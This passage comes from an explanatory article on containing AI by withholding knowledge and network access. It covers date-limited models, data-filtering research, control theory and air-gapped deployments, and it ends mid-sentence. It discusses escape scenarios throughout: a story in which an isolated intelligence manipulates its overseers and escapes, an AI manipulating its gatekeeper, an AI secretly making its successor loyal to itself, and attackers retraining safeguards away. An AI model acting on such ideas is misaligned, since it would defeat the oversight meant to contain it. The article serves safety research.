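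Writing computer programs was a harder test of going beyond the training text, since talkie's sources came from before the digital computer. Levine and colleagues showed such models a few examples of Python code and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem, and the models solved some of them. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. But every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples, and modern models did far better.

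Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is a much more demanding test, and no date-limited model has come close to passing it. That is weak evidence of what a much larger model could do, since talkie is tiny by current standards. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. That would still be only a few percent of what Qwen3 was trained on, and the supply of text from before 1931 is fixed.

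A model can produce fluent answers about subjects outside its knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese. Asked about the internet, it produced a fluent passage about manufacturing quotas in the style of Qing dynasty officials. It explained artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and when asked whether a cat could be emperor, it answered yes and then discussed filial piety. People using a knowledge-isolated AI for real work would need a separate way to tell when a question was beyond its knowledge.

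Developers might also greatly underestimate what a model knows if they test it only straight after pretraining. Luo and colleagues asked talkie about events from before its cutoff, and the pretrained version gave fully correct answers to just 2.9% of the questions. After further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation, talkie got 34.5% right. Most of that knowledge was presumably in the weights before the further training.

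Some later knowledge got through despite the date limits. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and had a little information about the United Nations. TypewriterLM's output referred to the 1964 Civil Rights Act, because a library had dated every volume in a series by the year the series began. Such leaks affected fewer than 1% of the later events that Luo and colleagues asked about.

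As a safety measure, an early cutoff would exclude nearly everything about computers, software and AI from the training data, but it would leave in material on how to influence people. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse partly from etiquette guides and letter-writing manuals, which explain how to make a good impression. Flattery, bribery and blackmail were also familiar subjects well before 1930. A more capable model of this kind might therefore know how to manipulate the person guarding it, even if it had no idea how to hack its server.

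### Could a superintelligence work out the rest?

Withholding human knowledge from an AI would be useless if a sufficiently intelligent system could reconstruct it from almost nothing. Yudkowsky argues that such a system could do something close to this in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that puts humanity in the position of an isolated AI.

In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. People treat the pattern as bits. The stars stop after about a month and a half, when people have 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Scientists work out that the bits are a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then people have a good theory of the other universe's physics, and the next few pictures look almost exactly as they expect.

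The senders are slow-witted aliens running our universe as a simulation. Over a very long time for humans, people study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and then trick a stranger into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines in the aliens' world. For the aliens, only about three days have passed since they started talking to us.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though not necessarily as its favorite theory. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, since on average one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he thinks this limit is too high to be reassuring.

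The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023, agreeing that the first few images would be very informative. From two images of a slightly rotated apple, a superintelligence might infer that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and a third image would let it start thinking about acceleration. After that, each image adds less because it mostly repeats the earlier ones. titotal adds that a higher-resolution camera doesn't help if the extra pixels carry no new information.

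The apple also gives misleading evidence about gravity. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side fall straight down without visibly moving closer. Their attraction would move two 100-gram apples half a meter apart by only about a nanometer each in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in the 1790s, he needed a heavy lead ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

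An AI that had seen only the apples would therefore have simpler explanations available. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's theory, it would have to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple lay out of view. General relativity would be even harder to infer. One of its best early confirmations was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found only after many years of precise observation.

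titotal illustrated the article with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither theory of gravity, so no amount of thought could have found one there.

Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. A mind that had explored a great deal of mathematics might well have the equations of general relativity on a long list of candidates, since they are short, but such a list isn't much use to someone who has to build a satellite. titotal takes the passage to make a stronger claim, that the superintelligence would give the theory a fairly high probability, and titotal's reply is convincing against that claim.

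The story gives data a larger role than its moral suggests. The aliens chose to send clear pictures and later to teach people their language. Once online, people read the aliens' physics papers and learned more from the experiments in them than the aliens had. So the final escape relied on a huge amount of the aliens' recorded knowledge.

Some kinds of missing knowledge would probably be easier for an AI to reconstruct than others. The basic laws of physics are compact and hold everywhere, so a few well-chosen measurements could reveal a lot about them. Human bodies and languages are the product of long chains of accidents, so an AI can't derive the side effects of a drug, or the English word for "door", from first principles. Some facts about the future may be impossible to know. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale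 of atoms can grow until it affects things people can see, and no amount of intelligence can compensate for that uncertainty.

This makes knowledge isolation look slightly more promising, provided that the AI's operators withhold the data, although their questions would still reveal some of it. The dispute hardly matters for current language models, because they were trained on physics textbooks.

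### A limit on what a controller can do

A theorem from physics puts the connection between knowledge and power more exactly. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd considered a controller, which could be a thermostat or an AI, that tries to bring some system into a definite state. They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

- X is the initial state of the system, and C is the action the controller chooses.
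- H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Ten fair coins that nobody has looked at have an entropy of ten bits.
- ΔH_closed is how much a controller reduces the system's entropy when it can observe the system before it acts. Engineers call this closed-loop control, or feedback.
- ΔH_open is the most that a controller can reduce it without observing anything (open-loop control).
- I(X; C) is the mutual information between X and C, or how many bits the controller's choice reveals about the state of the system. It is zero if the controller hasn't looked.

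Suppose a coin lies under a cup, equally likely to be heads or tails, and the controller can turn it over or leave it. Without looking, the controller can't improve the odds of heads, so ΔH_open is zero. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can guarantee heads, which removes exactly one bit of uncertainty. If there were ten coins and it could look at only three, it could guarantee heads for only those three. A controller with a machine that sets any coin to heads, whatever its position, could set all ten to heads without looking, so information would add nothing.

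Observing the system reduces the controller's uncertainty about it by I(X; C) bits. As Touchette and Lloyd explain in a longer paper, the controller is then in the same position as one that acts without observing, except that it faces fewer possibilities. Its action can remove at most another ΔH_open bits, and adding the two amounts gives the bound.

For this to work, ΔH_open has to be the best result from any starting situation, including a very favorable one. Suppose a million switches are in random positions, and a reset button that turns them all off is locked behind a 50-bit code. A controller that learns the code can remove a million bits of uncertainty with 50 bits of information. This is consistent with the theorem, because someone who happened to enter the right code could do the same without looking. But it means a small amount of secret information can give access to a great deal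 of power that somebody has already built.

The theorem is therefore only partly reassuring about harm. An AI that knows nothing about its gatekeeper can't tailor an argument to that person, and an AI with no information about a random 50-bit password has to guess among about a quadrillion possibilities, however long it thinks. But a lot of harm doesn't require such specific knowledge. Cutting a hospital's power endangers patients even if the AI doesn't know who they are. Similarly, access still counts in Luuk's formula when knowledge is zero.

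The same limit applies to usefulness. A doctor who can't examine a patient can only prescribe whatever works best on average, and an isolated AI is in a similar position with a disease it has no data on. The inequality applies to both helping people and manipulating them, so withholding information from an AI will reduce its ability to do either. Developers can still choose which information to withhold, which is the idea behind proposals like STEM AI.

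The bound also applies to one action at a time, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) explains. An AI that talks to its gatekeeper for a month gets new information from every reply. If it was trained on the web, it already knows what tends to work on people in general before the first reply. The theorem assumes that the controller picks the best available action, but an AI that had never read about people might not know which action that is.

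In some tasks, a controller needs a steady supply of new information. Touchette and Lloyd apply their result to a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties keep growing. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, the controller must gain at least one bit per step just to stop it from growing. An AI that helps manage an epidemic faces a similar problem, since even accurate data on last month's infections soon goes out of date.

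## Can chosen knowledge be kept out of a language model?

A model whose training text stops in 1930 lacks information about computer security, but also about useful subjects such as the structure of DNA. Developers can instead train a model on most human writing and leave out a chosen subject. Most research of this kind aims to prevent misuse, such as a user getting help with a biological weapon. The same methods could keep an isolated model from learning how to escape.

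### Filtering documents

Developers often deal with dangerous knowledge after pretraining, by teaching the model to refuse certain questions or by adjusting its weights to suppress what it has learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that anyone who can retrain a model can consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps. They tried to stop the model from learning the material in the first place:

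1. They took 24,453 scientific papers on biology relevant to weapons and had a language model extract technical terms from them.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents passed and needed no further check.
3. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples, scored the remaining documents, and the filter removed those above a threshold. A stricter version skipped this step and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms.
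4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left, repeating some of it so that every model saw the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens.

Even the two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models, which had 6.9 billion weights each, on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

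| Filter | Weapons-related biology | Same subject, harder version | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term search only, then both stages for the last 9% of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The strict filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. It lowered the model's score on general tests by about half a point and its biology score on the harder version to the level of guessing. The model with the milder filter did slightly better on the general tests than the unfiltered one, but each was trained only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

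O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on weapons-related biology for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. But the attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not very much. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material than computing power, since the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

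Anthropic tried document filtering in the same month, with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, losing a third of its margin over guessing. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose, but the mathematics results were too noisy to show whether performance had changed. The unfiltered model scored only nine points above guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with much more of this knowledge.

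Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can score well in testing and still fail in use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the most accurate of their six classifiers. But when they used it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They had tested the classifiers on AI-written documents and suspect that these differed too much from real web pages.

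Outsiders know little about how companies use such filters. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a 2025 test in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

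Removing text may also harm models more as developers run short of training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters for low-quality text and found that a developer with limited data may get the best model by not filtering at all. Those filters had a different purpose, but a weapons filter that discards 8% of documents also discards a lot of harmless science.

### Filtering words

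Much of that waste comes from judging whole documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Whole-document filters can also miss a dangerous paragraph in a harmless article, and models can learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases in English web pages.

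Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" might refer to an infection or to a computer program. In one version, the model can read a flagged token but never learns to predict it. In the other, a blank marker replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

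The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to preserve everything else, including biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one 7,000th of the computing used to train the filtered model. When they filtered out whole documents instead, it was about a 30th. Both methods worked better on larger models.

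The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, but had no noticeable effect on their knowledge of other sciences or the humanities. The models that never saw the medical tokens were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After that training, they refused these questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals on other subjects.

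These models are very small by current standards, and the trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses. Their classifier made errors on about 11% of tokens, measured against imperfect labels.

### Putting knowledge in removable parts

A developer who filters virology out of the training data gets a model that can't help a vaccine laboratory. Serving both the laboratory and the public would mean training two models, which is very expensive for the largest ones. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling which weights each piece of training data can change. Knowledge of a chosen subject then collects in one part of the network, which developers can later delete.

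Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this into a method called GRAM. They add several small modules to each layer of the model, one for every restricted subject. The combined output of a layer's core and modules is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where h is the input, E₁ is the large core that every user gets, and each of the other E's is a module. Each m is 1 if its module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the core learns from only some of these papers (half of them, in the main experiment). Ordinary text always trains the core. Turning off the virology module afterwards removes most of what the model learned specifically from virology.

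Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM matched separately filtered models at both keeping and removing these subjects, did nearly as well as an ordinary model on everything else, and took one training run instead of five. In an earlier test on children's stories, GRAM performed on ordinary stories like a standard model that had completed 94% of its training, compared with 96% for filtering. Shilov and colleagues used a related method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, which reduced performance about as much as cutting training computation by 5 or 6%.

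GRAM has a clear advantage when developers can't label all their data. With labels on only half of it, the filtered model reached the level of an ordinary model 85% of the way through training on the subjects it was supposed to lack. GRAM reached 60%. Once the virology module has begun to specialize, it apparently absorbs much of the unlabeled virology too. (Even 60% sounds high, but these scores count every word of a virology paper, most of which is ordinary English.)

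These results hold for models of up to 5 billion weights, and nobody has shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Some subjects may be impossible to separate. Attacking a program and fixing it both start with finding a flaw, so a module for attacks would probably contain much of the skill needed for defense.

Developers would find it convenient to apply the method to models they already have. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move knowledge of hazardous biology from a finished model into new, removable parts. Deleting those parts left much of the knowledge in the model, and removing the rest took a further cleanup step.

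### Facts that a model can work out

Filters check each passage separately, but a model learns from all of them together. Suppose a developer deletes every passage that states the location of a secret laboratory. If three harmless documents each mention its distance from a different city, those distances are usually enough to locate it on a map.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, showed that language models can draw this kind of conclusion. In one task, the researchers trained a model on distances between known cities and an unknown one, which they labeled only with a number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning, though no training example had named it. GPT-4 was better at such tasks than GPT-3.5.

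In a related test, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of imaginary chatbots, but on none of their conversations. When later shown typical replies, the model could correctly name at least one of the chatbots.

Both experiments made the inference easier than it would be in pretraining, because the researchers gave the model a concentrated set of clues to a single answer. In ordinary training data, clues to a removed fact might be rare and spread among trillions of tokens. A filter that removes a whole subject also removes most of the clues. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on a lot of general science, and they still scored no better than chance on the harder test. But a much more capable model might do better with the same material, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question.

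Some removed facts will be easier for a model to work out than others, just as the laws of physics are easier to deduce than the side effects of drugs. Much practical laboratory knowledge is probably among the harder facts, because people found it by trial and error and it may be impossible to derive from a textbook.

### Looking up what the filter removed

A model that can read a missing fact doesn't have to infer it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that a model trained without a dangerous ability may acquire it through online search.

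Knowledge isolation depends partly on network isolation. If a filtered model has live web access, it can look up the documents its developers removed from its training data. A stored copy of the web avoids this only if the developers filter the copy too. Even if the model is air-gapped, a user can paste the missing text into the conversation.

A filtered model with a search tool can look up what was filtered out. How much this matters depends on what the filter is for. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can give a model a search tool could search without the model. That is fairly reassuring if the model is weak, but less so if it can explain a paper its user doesn't understand. If the worry is that a misaligned model will learn how to defeat its own safeguards, the texts that matter most are those it can find on its own, and cutting its internet connection removes the easiest source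 of them.

The test also measured a simple skill, because O'Brien and colleagues chose questions that a layperson could easily answer with the summary. Reading a paragraph doesn't give a model a virologist's expertise. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat medical terms from a prompt but almost always misused them. A stronger model, however, could study a whole textbook in a longer prompt.

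O'Brien and colleagues had some success with a second safeguard called circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Models with this safeguard often failed the questions even when given text containing the answer. No combination of defenses the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied that text.

A filtered model's dependence on supplied text can also be useful. A company could give everyone the same filtered model but let only trusted biologists use it with a restricted library. The company wouldn't need removable modules, although the model might use the library less expertly than one that had learned the subject in training.

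### Leaving out writing about AI

Web training data probably includes papers on containing AI, which developers could also filter out. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes leaving out research on AI safety and machine learning. It argues that this would barely reduce the model's general ability, because the main safety forums make up only a tiny part of a training set of trillions of tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work.

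One reason to leave material out of a model's training data is to withhold knowledge the model could use, such as how researchers disguise a test as real work. Kyle O'Brien, Spencer Kitts and colleagues pretrained models without information on subverting safeguards. They report that the models knew significantly less about that subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

The other reason to keep knowledge out of a model is to influence its character. Much of what people have written about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that lie or seize power, and a model playing the part of an AI assistant might follow those examples.

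Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion weights. One trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on the same text with about 9% of the documents removed, including most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% AI-written documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in difficult situations for one model and well for the other.

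The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Some questions resembled situations in the added documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers hadn't used for those documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
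|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even though that model was also trained on all the usual stories about dangerous machines. Part of the difference remained after the models were trained as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, against 9% for the model with good examples. Surprisingly, after this training the model with bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to correct.

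Neither approach reduced ability much. After chat training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven tests, the filtered model 48%, and the model with good examples 45%. Adding the good examples only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and that model averaged 47%.

The tests gave weak models two-option questions, and a model that selects the honest option on a test might not be honest in a long task with real opportunities to cheat. Tice and colleagues also didn't use the heavy reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on, and that training might override habits from pretraining.

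Still, the results fit a distinction that O'Brien and colleagues had suggested. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from a few documents, so removing those documents works. Tendencies such as rudeness or dishonesty don't depend on particular facts, and a model may need examples of bad behavior to learn what to avoid. Many of the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The filtered model had hardly any such examples.

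A serious objection to filtering out all writing about AI is that the model, like Hubinger's STEM AI, would be much less useful for safety research. A model that has never read about deceptive AI would be badly prepared to look for it or to advise a government on the risks of AI. The filtering might also backfire during training. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards cheating by mistake, and a model that had never read about this problem would have less reason to treat the cheating as an error.

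A narrower filter would avoid some of these problems. Tice and colleagues think it may be worth removing details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, while keeping general discussion of AI and adding good examples. Developers could also put the sensitive details in a removable module and switch it on only for safety researchers. The researchers would need to contain that version more strictly than the released one, because it would contain information about how it is monitored.

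## What does an AI lose without the internet?

A disconnected model keeps what it learned in training but can't look things up or act on other computers. Developers often test the same model with and without tools, which gives a fairly good measure of how much looking things up helps. Tasks that require acting on other computers, such as sending email, become impossible, so that loss doesn't need a test.

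### Scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. They are hard even for specialists and designed so that a quick web search won't answer them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September model, Claude Fable 5.1, gives results with reasoning alone and with the added ability to search the web, open pages and run code. The figures below for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' documents.

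| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Without tools, Fable 5.1 missed 39.1% of the questions. Tools corrected about a tenth of those errors, compared with almost a fifth of GPT-5.5's. Better models may need the web less. The last three models in the table may also be close to the highest score the exam allows, since they score within 1.4 points of each other with tools and some of the official answers are probably wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that published research conflicted with about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers.

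These gains probably overstate how much a model would lose behind an air gap, because they combine web access with code execution, and a disconnected computer can still run code. Web access can also raise a score by letting a model find the exam's answers online. To prevent this, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model look for copied answers, which it marked wrong.

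Some older comparisons measure the effect of search alone. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o correctly answered 38% of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and that a version with web search correctly answered 90%. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained either to reason from memory or to use a search engine. Over seven sets of factual questions, the model averaged 27.2% from memory and 39.5% with Google. The difference was largest on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things, where the score rose from 27.4% to 54.6%.

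The loss is greatest on questions written for web research, such as those in OpenAI's BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. R&D World lists scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, both with web access. When OpenAI introduced the test in 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing, and o1, a stronger reasoning model, scored 9.9%. Newer models presumably retain more from training, but many of the answers appear on only a few web pages, and facts that rare tend to be lost in training.

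### Work that needs no connection

An AI loses little of its ability in mathematics without the internet. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users, tried 49 research problems four times each. It succeeded in 91.3% of attempts without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of five successes in 196 attempts. The problems came from papers posted in June 2026, and Anthropic can't rule out that some of those papers were in the training data.

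Models can also program well offline. In ProgramBench, a model gets a finished program and its manual, but not its source code, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small text tools to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts video. The rules forbid internet access, and Fable 5.1's versions passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. That figure excludes 34 programs, which Anthropic left out because the originals failed more than a tenth of the tests. Internet access would mostly spoil the test, because a model could download the original source code.

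Everyday programming depends on the internet because programmers constantly install other people's libraries, and a model that has never seen the latest version of a library will write code for an old one. A company can solve much of this by keeping its own copies of the libraries and manuals on the isolated network. An isolated model loses even less when it works on documents the user supplies. A lawyer who wants a model to compare two contracts has to supply them with or without the internet, although an isolated model might miss last month's court ruling on one of the clauses.

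Other jobs fail outright without a connection. A disconnected model has no current information on news, weather or local restaurants, all of which OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* mentions. Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, so it already lacked most of that summer's events when Anthropic released it. If a customer installed it behind an air gap that September and used it for a year, its knowledge would be 15 months old by the end. The model also couldn't buy a train ticket, answer a letter or repair a server in another city. It could draft the reply or write the repair commands, but a person would have to send them.

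A model without search also has to identify which questions it can't answer reliably from memory. When Anthropic tested models on factual questions with nothing to consult, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. Users of a connected model can check an answer by following a link, but users behind an air gap can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones without a reference book.

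### Air gaps in real use

Organizations already run capable models on disconnected networks, usually to protect secrets rather than to contain an AI. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies to use on secret material. The model could read files but not learn from them, which kept secrets out of its weights. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists whose work includes nuclear security. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that it said US agencies were already using in classified settings. It listed strategic planning, operational support and intelligence analysis among their uses.

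Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell disconnected systems that can run AI, according to Fierce Network's *Air-gapped clouds fill a weird niche. Here's what you need to know*. Fierce Network expects the military, banks, hospitals and industrial companies to be among the early customers.

To update these systems, customers get new versions from a secure repository and install them on the disconnected machine, according to a Google executive interviewed by Fierce Network. People also move data in and out by hand. Model size is not much of an obstacle, since a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

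Each delivery could let in something unwanted. Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have crossed an air gap on a USB drive. A laboratory trying to contain an AI would also have to worry about what any drive carried back out.

These deployments isolate an AI less than the term "air-gapped" suggests. A classified network can link thousands of computers in many buildings. Thousands of people might read the output of a model on such a network, and the model might have access to many secret files. If it were misaligned, the air gap would keep it off the public internet but leave it among some of the government's most sensitive systems. Agencies evidently think disconnected models are worth having, though they publish little about how well the models perform.

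### Learning to search from an imitation

A box could contain a substitute for the web. Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to want one too, because reinforcement learning can take hundreds of thousands of searches, and search companies charge for them. Sun and colleagues replaced the search engine with a language model that makes up the search results:

1. They had a model answer questions with a real search engine and kept its queries and the documents it found. A language model labeled each document as useful or "noisy" (no help with the query).
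2. They trained another model to write documents of either type on request. Its instructions include the question and the correct answer, so it can write a useful document even about a fact it never learned.
3. The model in training then practices with this imitation. It reasons, sends a query, reads five invented documents of about 30 words each, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. Its reward depends on how closely the words of its answer match the correct one.
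4. The imitation gradually returns more noisy documents.

At step i of m, the probability of a noisy document is

p = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3.

Only a third of the increase in probability happens in the first half of training. The rest comes in the second half, after the model has learned the basics.

Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with several imitations and with Google. They then tested every version with real Google searches.

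| Search engine during training | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 8.8% |
| Imitation with 3 billion weights | 30.5% |
| Imitation with 7 billion weights | 33.5% |
| Imitation with 14 billion weights | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |

The largest imitation scored 1.7 points higher than Google, but this is probably due more to the rising difficulty than to the quality of the invented documents. When Sun and colleagues kept half the documents noisy throughout, the score was 32.6%, almost the same as with Google.

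The model learned from the imitation when to search and how to deal with useless results, and it could apply this skill to real pages it had never seen. The invented documents are much less useful as a source of facts. A boxed model that relied on such an imitation in its actual work would be consulting another model's memory, including that model's mistakes, so it needs real documents for that work.

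### Practicing on a fixed collection

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions and answers from BrowseComp and had it find web pages that supported each answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. To make the search harder, the researchers broke each question into simpler ones, searched Google for those, and added the pages it returned. The whole collection is about 3.2 billion characters, small enough to fit on a cheap USB drive.

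Of the original 1,266 questions, 830 remained after this process. The researchers dropped 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the pages that o3 cited. Although o3 had made up some of those addresses, others belonged to real pages that the researchers couldn't copy. A stored copy of the web will therefore have gaps even where someone has tried hard to fill them.

The search software inside the box makes a large difference. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with a neural network that matches meanings. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%. With the neural network, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question. If it had no stored collection and a clerk outside the air gap took two minutes to run each search and bring back the results, the searches for one question would take about 45 minutes.

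*BrowseComp-Plus* tests how well a model finds something that is definitely in the collection. Chen and colleagues knew the answers beforehand and made sure the collection included the supporting pages. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a small collection can replace the web.

Other researchers have used stored pages for training. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) went online once to find 10,000 pages that supported the answers to about 6,000 difficult questions. They mixed these with 15 million ordinary web pages and then worked offline. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, searched the collection without seeing the answers, sometimes using its tools more than 100 times on one question. Training a smaller model to imitate about 55,000 of its successful attempts took about eight hours on eight chips.

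The smaller model scored 54.8% on *BrowseComp-Plus*, compared with 20.8% for NVIDIA's standard version. More importantly, it improved on tests that use the live web, though it had never trained on it. Its score rose from 10.6% to 26.3% on the original BrowseComp, and from 50.5% to 64.1% on GAIA, a test of practical research questions. Working offline also helped Li and colleagues study failures. Because the collection never changes, they could trace whether a failed attempt had missed the right page or had opened it and overlooked the answer.

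In *SearchMaster*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) went further and had the model write its own questions. It starts from a random stored document, follows a chain of facts through other documents, and writes a question that should require the whole chain. A frozen copy of the original model rejects any question that it can answer from memory or whose answer the documents don't support. The model then tries to answer each remaining question eight times.

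The model earns a reward for writing a good question as well as for answering one. A question that it always or never answers correctly earns only 0.2. Otherwise the reward is

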